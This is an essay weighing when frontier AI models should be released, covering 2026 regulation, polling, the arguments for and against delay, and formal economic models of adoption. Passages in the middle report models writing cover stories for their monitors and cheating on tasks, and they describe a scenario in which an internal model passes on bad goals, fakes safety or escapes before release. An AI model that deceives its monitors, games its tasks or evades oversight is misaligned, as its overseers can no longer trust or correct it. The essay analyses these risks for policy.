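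The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will form a safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards should follow by January 31, 2027. These steps are useful, and unlike the June order they could cover models that a company uses only internally. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the published commitments requires a company to hold a release until they finish.

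Congress has considered stronger measures. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal program to evaluate advanced AI, and their bill would bar companies from deploying advanced systems without taking part. They say that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" that a person can activate. The switch would help after something goes wrong, but only with copies of a model that its developer still controls.

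The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that larger developers would have heavier duties. Solender reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on AI before the November elections and that he warned against smothering innovation.

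An earlier draft from two of the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI for three years but leave state laws on its use in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Whether that would weaken mitigation depends on what the federal law put in their place.

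### What California and New York require before release

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

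SB 53 therefore requires a company to produce a document before release, but it sets no safety standard that the model must meet, and California can't stop a launch on the grounds that the risk is too high. A company that breaks its own published framework can still face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

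New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act is close to California's law, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. It takes effect in January 2027.

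California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

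A practical objection to the stricter bills is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model's risk is unreasonable, so a developer could not be sure it was obeying the law until a court decided. But that uncertainty is also why people want a check before release. A law that requires only disclosure lets the company that profits from the release judge whether the risk is reasonable.

### The European Union's sequence

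The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, applied first, in February 2025. Duties for developers of *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks, followed in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

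The heaviest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Developers must test such models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the lighter duties but not from these, so the EU is stricter than the American framework on open-weight models with systemic risk, whose release cannot be undone.

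The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get the European Commission's approval before they launch a model. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act comes closer to putting mitigation first. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though the Commission can question that judgment afterwards. The code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

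The Act goes further for "high-risk" uses, which include software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or decides who gets public benefits. Before selling such a system, the company that makes it must show that it meets standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In most cases the company does this check itself. This is the clearest example of putting mitigation first among the laws described here, but the EU has postponed it. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

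The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. That is a real difficulty, because companies can't show that they meet standards that don't exist. But lawmakers chose to delay the rules rather than delay the systems until the rules were ready, so European employers and banks may keep using the systems in the meantime.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Lawmakers could move fast here because, unlike with software that sorts job applications, the harm is easy to recognize and the apps have almost no legitimate use.

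### China, India and Britain

China's government has set the most direct goal for spreading AI. In August 2025 its State Council published the AI Plus policy, which calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of the relevant uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, welfare and government. It also includes passages on security, but its numerical targets are for adoption.

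China combines a fast national rollout of AI with checks on individual services. Its 2023 rules require a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These requirements are stricter than anything in the June order, although Trump claimed in his September post that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". The rules have mainly served to control content, and a model that passes the assessment may still be dangerous in other ways.

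The series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023 with one on safety. India hosted the 2026 summit, and the declaration issued in New Delhi that February concentrates on who benefits from AI. It refers to a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to the basic resources for building and using AI. This emphasis is easy to understand, because people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI very little, and delay does the most harm where people have few other ways to get a doctor's or a teacher's advice. The declaration also treats safety as important, but it sets no condition that a developer must meet before offering access.

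Britain put human control first in its proposal of November 30, 2026. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", a set of principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. For now, Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release with the companies' consent. Levi and colleagues consider this government role more established than its American counterpart.

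### Which risks and uses come first

The table leaves out promises and pending bills, and compares what a developer has to do before release.

| Measure | What it covers | Before release | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Closed models with advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees | Running, with unpublished terms |
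| California's SB 53 | Largest developers and models | Publish a risk report | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largest developers and models | Publish safety information | Starts January 2027 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Strictest for models above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Enforceable |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Hiring, credit, public benefits and others | Show that the system meets the standards | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
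| China's 2023 rules | Public services that can sway opinion | Pass a security assessment and register | In force |

The United States and the EU put the largest models first. Lawmakers associated these models mainly with cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. The June order is even narrower because its tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered model.

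Part of the reason is the size of the possible harm. Another is that it is easier to regulate a handful of companies that already test their models than the thousands of employers, banks and public offices that use AI. Large developers can absorb the cost, and a limit on computing power gives regulators a number to check, although computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

Governments have put off rules for AI in hiring, credit and public services, even though these uses already affect people who never chose to use AI. The US federal government has gone further than delay, according to the law firm Pillsbury, with the Justice Department intervening in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Ordinary discrimination laws still apply when a computer makes the decision, but rejected applicants have to discover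 and prove the discrimination afterwards, instead of the system being checked first.

Governments have also mostly not yet regulated internal deployment. The EU's Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the June order concerns only models that a company plans to release. SB 53 is a partial exception. It requires large developers to regularly send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but this doesn't give the state power to stop that use. A rule that applies only once a model is released would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

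### What people tell pollsters

Governments that put speed first can't easily claim that voters want this. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose speed.

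The Pew Research Center found a smaller majority with a different question. In August 2024 it asked 5,410 US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% said not far enough, while 21% said too far. The question doesn't mention safety or data security, and the answers may reflect what people expect from the government as well as what they want. Neither answer fits someone who trusts the government to regulate AI sensibly.

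The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favored fast, unregulated development. It is easy to support waiting for proof of safety when the question includes no drawbacks to waiting. The 64% also combines people who would wait with people who would never build it, so each group is smaller than that figure.

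The size of the majority depends heavily on which drawbacks pollsters mention. Gallup at least told people that rules might slow AI down, but not that this could delay medical treatments or put China ahead. Most people in the same survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The polls predate Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made people more cautious.

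A more basic problem is that the questions are about regulating or developing AI, not releasing it, so the answers don't show whether people want slower training, later access or both.

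## Arguments for and against waiting

A good argument for slower training is often a poor argument for later release, and vice versa. Most people who disagree about waiting accept that advanced AI is useful and dangerous, but they disagree mainly about what would happen during the delay.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harms from AI could be permanent, and a release is harder to reverse than a delay. A developer should therefore wait to release a model as long as nobody knows how dangerous it is.

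The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable, somebody has to estimate the risk in advance. If this is right, regulators can't rely on learning from accidents.

But waiting can also do permanent harm, because some people will die of diseases that a better model might have helped to cure. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of risk to humanity as a whole. A *step risk* comes from one event, such as building the first superintelligence. A *state risk*, such as nuclear war, adds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to lower the step risk, but it also prolongs the state risks that a safe superintelligence might end.

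McAleese guesses that each extra year of alignment research would lower the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so if they were the only other danger, delay would clearly reduce the total risk. Human-made dangers are much larger. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses a figure of 0.1% a year for all threats to humanity's future other than AI. At that rate, some years of delay would still reduce the total risk, but only if a year of research achieves anything close to what McAleese guesses.

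Restrictions can also be hard to undo. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that strict rules on developing models could create a severe imbalance of power that might be impossible to reverse. This is a serious objection to giving a few organizations sole control of AI for years, but a weak one to holding a single model back for a month.

### Costs that other people bear

A company that releases a model collects the revenue, but other people bear much of the harm, so it will tend to release too early unless somebody makes it wait. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes the same problem in ordinary software, where a security flaw doesn't hurt the developer until someone exploits it, and even then the losses often fall on other people.

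Someone could accept all of this and still think the company should pay for the harm rather than wait. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They give the example of self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety is part of why Waymo succeeded, and that regulators' power to revoke licenses helped.

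A handful of companies is not much evidence, and cars are an easy case because everyone can see whose car hit a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media was different, since researchers still dispute how much harm its feeds do. AI misuse may be even harder to trace. A hospital may never find out which model its attackers used, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

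It is uncertain whether companies release AI models too early. A release can harm people outside the company, but it can also bring them benefits that the company isn't fully paid for, such as when a cheap model helps a small charity secure its network.

### Building the defenses first

Attackers can use a new ability the day they get it, while defenders have to find money and then develop and install fixes. Many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff. So protective technology should arrive before the technology it protects against.

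Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He reasoned that people will probably invent most powerful technologies sooner or later, but can still influence the order. Supporters of a later version, *defensive acceleration* or d/acc, focus mostly on speeding up protection. Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, wants faster progress on cybersecurity and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Within AI, the same principle favors automating safety research before capabilities research.

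Soon after Biden's 2023 executive order, an article in Lawfare applied the idea to hacking. It proposed that AI systems that can find unknown software flaws should help repair them before hackers get access to such systems. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview roughly followed this plan.

The same technology often creates both the danger and the protection against it. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief, so nobody can build the defense before the threat exists, and the developer can only choose who gets the model first. Building defenses first is more promising in biology, because vaccines and protective equipment are of little use to an attacker. But a delay only postpones the harm if governments don't use the extra time to produce these defenses.

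### Finishing the safety work before the next stage

Each generation of AI needs its own safety work, which takes time. If developers build the next generation before finishing that work, they may lose control of it. So they must be able to hold capabilities back until the work is done. Carlsmith calls this *capability restraint*, and pacing is one form of it.

Carlsmith would have developers meet a safety standard before every stage, rather than take one long pause. He thinks any such system also needs a procedure for approving the next stage once developers meet the standard. Without one, he expects fewer countries to join and less alignment research to get done.

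How long developers should wait at each stage depends on the *safety tax*, the amount they must spend on making a system safe beyond what they spend on making it capable. This tax is arguably highest in the middle of AI's development. Systems about as smart as people can do only limited damage by themselves. By the time strong superintelligence exists, earlier systems may have worked out reliable ways to control it. In between, AI may automate capabilities research faster than safety research, because a model's skill is easier to measure than its safety.

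If so, developers should save most of their delay for systems that are somewhat smarter than people. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowdown to come late, when smarter AI can help with the safety work. But it recognizes that planning to stop later is dangerous, because the government may change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has reached the chosen milestone until it has passed a more dangerous one.

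The main practical objection is that restraint wears off. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the leading developers pause and a rogue project has a tenth of their computing power. It needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to catch up:

log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months

With a hundredth of their computing power, it would need about four and a half years. A pause would slow research on algorithms, but AI that helps with it would speed it up. Governments can monitor large data centers much more easily than this research, so Carlsmith thinks an international agreement could hold for a few years but doubts it could last for decades.

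Approving the next stage is also hard when rival countries are involved, because an American company might have to show its most valuable secrets to an international body with Chinese staff. Approval is much easier within one country. Aviation regulators, for example, already see confidential designs and don't build aircraft themselves.

### What people learn only from use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks are very hard to identify before people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. If tests before release miss many harms that appear in use, developers should release early, in small steps, and correct what goes wrong.

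Barak adds that failures are more likely to go unnoticed in a closed environment than in a service with millions of users. He thinks OpenAI's practice of *iterative deployment*, releasing each new model to the public in turn, has both spread the benefits and improved people's understanding of the risks.

Fixing problems as they appear in use works when failures are small and visible, and when someone can correct them. It would not work for an engineered pandemic. It also works badly for a model that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave, since ordinary use would look reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect organizations to test AI in less important work before trusting it with more important work. But engineers had not solved the problem by November 2026, when Mills reported that models were writing cover stories for their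 monitors.

A limited release can provide some of the same lessons as a wide release at lower risk, but it can't show how millions of people will use a model, including those with bad intentions.

### Access for defenders

The argument from resilience starts from the claim that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever anyone does. Defenders can use them too, and often have an advantage because they can examine their own systems from the inside. On this view, governments should therefore give defenders wide access and strengthen society's protections instead of trying to keep the capabilities secret.

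Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years been better than any person at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of defense. They argue that restricting AI models creates single points of failure. If everyone relies on a few approved models, one flaw exposes everyone, and if someone steals the weights of a restricted model, society is unprepared. They would rather place defenses where attacks arrive, such as email filters and secure browsers, which stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

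"AI as Normal Technology" takes a more qualified position than its title suggests. It sorts resilience measures into groups, most of which (such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers) should help whatever AI turns out to be. It concedes that open models and wide access could make a superintelligence harder to control, but it cautiously recommends them anyway and says that governments should be ready to change course.

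In May 2026, after Mythos Preview, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* granted that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". It suggests that restrictions would gain a few months at most, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. It also notes that when computer worms first appeared, 15-year-olds could take down major websites before defenders caught up.

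That episode is the best evidence against their own argument. Defenders may win in the end and still suffer badly in the first months. Barak also expects AI to favor defenders in cybersecurity, but he thinks attackers may adopt it earlier. On hacking, then, both sides can accept a short head start for defenders, but they disagree about how long it should be and who should get it. A head start for large technology companies does little for a rural hospital unless those companies fix the software it uses.

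Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more with Barak about biology, where they expect controls on materials and equipment to stop attackers whether or not the attackers have AI. Barak is less sure that defenders have the advantage there. He would have models refuse dangerous biological requests to allow time to build better defenses.

### Who holds the power

If advanced AI gives its users a large advantage and only a few people are allowed to use it, those few gain power over everyone else. Someone who wants to keep power spread out should therefore oppose restrictions on access. Barak thinks the press, the courts and ordinary citizens will need strong AI to keep watch on a government that already has it. He worries that a government could use AI agents to go after its opponents, since the agents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign.

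He also describes how caution could lead there. Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and bans the general release of new models. The strongest systems then serve only AI research and national security. China stops publishing open models and starts its own secret program. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first. The first steps of this story are plausible, though it is not a forecast.

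Barak argues more directly against keeping models in-house. He says national security and the training of new models are the riskiest uses of AI, so if a model is reliable enough for those, its developer should be able to make it safe enough for the public. He admits that a service with a billion users faces different attacks. This weakens his argument considerably, because a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous when criminals use it, and that risk is much smaller when only Anthropic's staff have access.

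Public access also spreads power less than it appears to. The company still owns the model and can change the terms, and whoever has more computers can run more copies. Not all restrictions concentrate power, either. Carlsmith is most worried about plans that merge AI development into one project or rely on one dominant country to enforce the rules. He is much less worried about a domestic regulator that can stop a company but controls no AI of its own. A rule that limits what companies do internally could spread power by shrinking their lead over everyone else.

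### Rivals who may not wait

If one company or country waits, the others will carry on and reach the same capability slightly later, perhaps with less care or worse intentions. So the one that waits loses influence without preventing the harm.

Many people treat the choice of whether to wait as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did for the AI companies. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the other to leave.

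His example has two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and if your rival does, 60%. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and power ends up somewhere between the two. If your rival is rushing, you should clearly rush too. If your rival is waiting, count extinction as zero and compare:

- rushing alone: 0.5 × the value of a world that you lead
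- both waiting: 0.9 × the value of a shared world

Waiting is better if a shared world is worth more than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%, of a world you lead. If the value of a shared world is halfway between that of a world you lead and one your rival leads, waiting is better whenever the rival's world is worth more than about 11% of yours. So a government that only moderately dislikes its rival should wait if the rival does, while one that thinks losing is almost as bad as extinction should rush whatever the rival does. A government that doesn't believe in the risk will also rush.

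The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It also warns that racing could backfire while American companies cannot protect their model weights from a foreign government, since China might get each new capability almost at once.

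Rivalry is a much weaker argument against holding back a model's release than against slowing its development, because public access lets competitors distill the model and use it in their own research. Withholding it from the public may therefore lengthen the company's lead, although the company also loses revenue it could have spent on the next model.

### When the public waits but the company does not

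Withholding a model from the public while using it internally avoids the problem of rivals, but it has a cost of its own. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project's notes, argues that this combination could make people less safe:

1. A company uses its newest model internally to do AI research, and so builds a stronger one.
2. If the internal model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass this on to its successor.
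3. The process repeats until some model is capable of taking over.
4. By then a check before public release is probably too late. The model may only appear safe, influence the decision to release it, or escape, and competition may force a release anyway.
5. In the meantime, a long delay leaves the public and most safety researchers unaware of what AI can do, and keeps its power in few hands.
6. So nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal deployment.

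The author calls this recommendation tentative. The steps illustrate a scenario in *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the near future, in which one misaligned system inside a company builds the next while the public uses models months behind. Part of this pattern already exists. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

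For **misuse**, the argument against waiting is weak in the short run, and the post's author mostly concedes that delay helps for the first weeks or months. Over one to five years, the author finds the effect unclear, because small, frequent releases let society adjust, while a long delay may end in a sudden jump in capabilities. The author would have released Mythos Preview soon after training because it did not pose a significant risk of *global* catastrophe, a threshold high enough to exclude a wave of attacks on hospitals. A secret model can also leak. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, points out that dangerous skills in hacking and biology appear first in internal models, so a thief could get such a model before most defenders knew those skills existed.

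The argument is much stronger for **misalignment**, which can do harm before any release, as it did at Hugging Face. But it relies on the doubtful claim that bad goals pass from one model to the next. Barak thinks today's models cheat on their tasks but don't secretly pursue goals of their own. If so, AI systems can still monitor one another. A model that uses a cover story to hide how it cheated may still have no goal beyond completing the task, so cover stories don't refute Barak's view, though they make it harder to check.

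Even if every step is correct, release does not necessarily make misalignment less likely. The benefit comes from what outsiders learn and do. But other companies can use a released model to speed up their own research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside of public release.

For **concentration of power**, the argument depends on how much advantage a lead gives. *Model access for third parties* guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. As AI gets better at speeding up research, insiders' advantage from this lag might grow from 2 times to 60 times. These numbers are speculative, but they explain why a delay that hardly matters today could matter a great deal later. The same post proposes giving outside safety researchers and auditors the same access as the company's staff. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such limited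 access loses most of the benefits of a public release. That seems too pessimistic for oversight, since a few auditors with such access could learn more than millions of customers.

The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research. The public would then probably get the model first, reversing the usual order. This would reduce secrecy and slow the research, but it would do nothing about misuse. If a model were safe enough for a company's own researchers but too dangerous for the public, the rule would delay the safer use along with the more dangerous one.

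The post also lists laws that might widen the gap, including California's SB 53. SB 53 seems unlikely to do so, because it requires a report, not a waiting period. An export control or a government request to limit a release is a better example, unless it also restricts the company's own use.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for both sides of the debate. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

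Social media is an example of how hard it is to decide when to regulate a technology. When the feeds were new, a rule about how they worked would have been easier to introduce, but few people could have said what it should be. Billions of people now use the feeds, which makes a rule harder to introduce, and researchers still disagree about the harm.

People who favor waiting can argue for acting early, while AI is easier to control. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* proposes that regulation start before a developer builds the model. But regulators know the least at that stage, so they may stop the wrong thing. People who favor diffusion can argue that regulators will learn what they need to know only once AI is in use. But if they are right, regulators will learn it after companies have rebuilt their work around AI and voters have come to rely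 on it, when rules would be harder to impose.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this favors offering a model as a service, which the developer can withdraw, over releasing its weights openly. It also favors small releases over large ones, and restrictions that expire unless renewed. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends building governments' capacity to oversee AI before anyone knows exactly which rules they will need. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* emphasizes reacting quickly to unforeseeable impacts. These recommendations fit together fairly well, because reacting quickly requires institutions that already exist.

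If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally, the company's research still comes to depend on the model, while outsiders learn almost nothing about what might need correcting.

### The factual questions

Values explain part of the disagreement, such as how much someone fears a rival's victory or cares about future generations. But much of it turns on questions that evidence could help to answer:

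- **How long does a delay last?** If others will offer the same capability within weeks, holding a model back achieves little.
- **What do defenders finish in that time?** Repairs that they would have made just as fast after a release don't count in favor of waiting.
- **Whom does access help more?** The answer may favor defenders in hacking and attackers in biology, so one rule for both could be a mistake.
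- **How much does use reveal that tests miss?** This matters most for harms that are small enough to correct.
- **How fast does safety research reduce the risk?** The answer decides whether a delay of several years is worth what it costs.
- **How much do internal models speed up the next ones, and do they pass on their faults?** If they do both, a limit on public access comes too late to prevent a loss of control.
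- **Would rivals slow down too?** They have more reason to if they believe the danger is real and can check that the others have slowed down.

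## Formal models of when and how fast to release

Much of the disagreement about waiting is over how large the risk is, how fast it falls and how much people lose in the meantime. Formal models put these quantities into equations. The equations can't supply the true values, but they show which values would change the answer.

In a hypothetical example, a company has a new AI model that would give the public 1 unit of benefit a year. Releasing it now has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do 40 units of harm. If the company first spends a year on safety work, the chance falls to 2%.

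- Gain from waiting: (0.05 − 0.02) × 40 = 1.2
- Cost of waiting: one year of benefits = 1

The company should wait, but only by a narrow margin. If the year's work would cut the risk only to 3%, the gain would be 0.8, and the company should release the AI model now. Waiting breaks even if the work cuts the risk by 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 percentage points.

The size of the risk matters less here than how fast it is falling. Suppose a second year of work would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth only 0.4 units (1% of 40), less than the loss from another year's delay, so the company should release after one year even though a 2% risk remains. Someone who finds this reckless probably thinks the catastrophe would do far more than 40 units of harm.

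Waiting can also help by giving the company time to find out whether the AI model is dangerous, even if the model gets no safer. Suppose that 5% of such AI models are dangerous, and that a year of tests would expose 60% of the dangerous ones. The company would then cancel the release in 3% of cases, and the chance of a catastrophe would again fall to 2%. But the tests are worth nothing if the company would release the model whatever the result.

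The example assumes that no rival releases something similar during the year. The equations in all the formal models below make the same assumption, so they are a better guide for a government that controls a technology than for a company in a race.

### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be very harmful. It covers workplace adoption, sector by sector, and not when a developer should offer access.

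In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, which improves faster. A disaster may occur, in which the new technology turns out to have harmful uses. If it does, each sector that has switched suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become by then, and some of these sectors can't switch back. For example, once schools depend on language models for teaching, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they turn out to harm learning.

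Nobody has to use the technology to learn about the danger. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. If μ is the probability that there will be a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if there is one, then

rate of change of μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05 per year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

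A sector should switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (discounted loss from being stuck with the new technology)

where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As μ falls, this becomes true for one sector after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The best path is therefore gradual. It is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

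One result is surprising: if the new technology improves faster, the economy should often adopt it more slowly. The reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. A sector that is stuck suffers it every year, and the discounted total is the first year's damage multiplied by

1 ÷ (discount rate − growth rate of the new technology)

With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2.6%, the total discounted damage is about 71 times the first year's damage. With growth of 3.8%, it is 500 times. The benefits grow too, but at the faster rate a few years' delay loses only a small share of a very large total. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower growth and almost 60 with the faster.

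Acemoglu and Lensman can guarantee this result only after a certain date, because a technology that improves faster also overtakes the old one sooner, which is a reason to adopt it earlier. They also assume that after a disaster the damage in every sector is at least as large as the benefit. The 60-year figure is fragile because the best amount of adoption in these equations falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate, and the 3.8% growth rate is already very close to the 4% discount rate.

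Unregulated firms would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Automated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector would fix both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors choose when to adopt it. The EU's duties for high-risk uses have a similar aim, but the EU postponed them and let the uses continue.

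### Learning from use

In this account, society would learn about the technology's harms just as fast if nobody used it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harms only through use. Assuming learning by doing instead can reverse the account's conclusion.

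His model has two periods. Adopting AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner thinks AI is harmful with probability μ. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely the planner is to notice any harm before the second.

Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Adopting AI everywhere in the first period reveals for certain whether it is harmful, and if it is, the planner stops. The expected payoff is

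(b − μd) + β(1 − μ)b

where β is the weight on the second period. This is positive when

μ < (1 + β)b ÷ (d + βb)

(The manuscript prints a minus sign in the last bracket, but its own payoffs give a plus.)

For example, let b be 1, d be 4 and β be 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%, while one who learns from use should adopt it at anything up to about 39%. At 35%, the planner who learns expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain about 0.59 in the second, because by then the planner will know whether to continue.

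If adoption is permanent, the planner should be more careful but may still want to experiment. With the same numbers, being able to learn means that a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% should at first adopt AI in about 69% of its possible uses instead of all of them, and one who puts it at 26% should adopt it in about 47% instead of none.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work when a product behaves much the same inside and outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials mostly do. They work badly when the harm depends on how people respond. An AI system that writes essays may demotivate students at first and later give them better ways to learn, and a short test would catch only the first effect.

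By this standard, hacking ability can be studied fairly well in the laboratory, since testers can measure before release whether an AI model can break into a system. Effects on jobs, schools and politics are much harder to test in advance. The case for early release is therefore better for social harms that build up slowly than for the hacking risks of an AI model like Claude Mythos Preview.

Learning from use also does little to justify release when the possible harm is very large. If the damage is 40 times the benefit, as in the opening example, learning raises the highest acceptable risk only from 2.5% to about 4.6%. Even perfect learning doesn't justify a large risk when the first evidence of danger may be a catastrophe.

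Gans adds that governments can reduce the damage itself, and that the more they do this, the less they need to learn through early adoption. Some of these measures have to come first. For example, a digital library with time stamps that nobody can alter would let people tell real historical records from AI forgeries, but it would be of little use if it were built after the forgeries appeared.

### A speed limit that depends on the evidence

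People usually learn in both ways at once, and the company often knows more than the regulator. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines all of this in one model.

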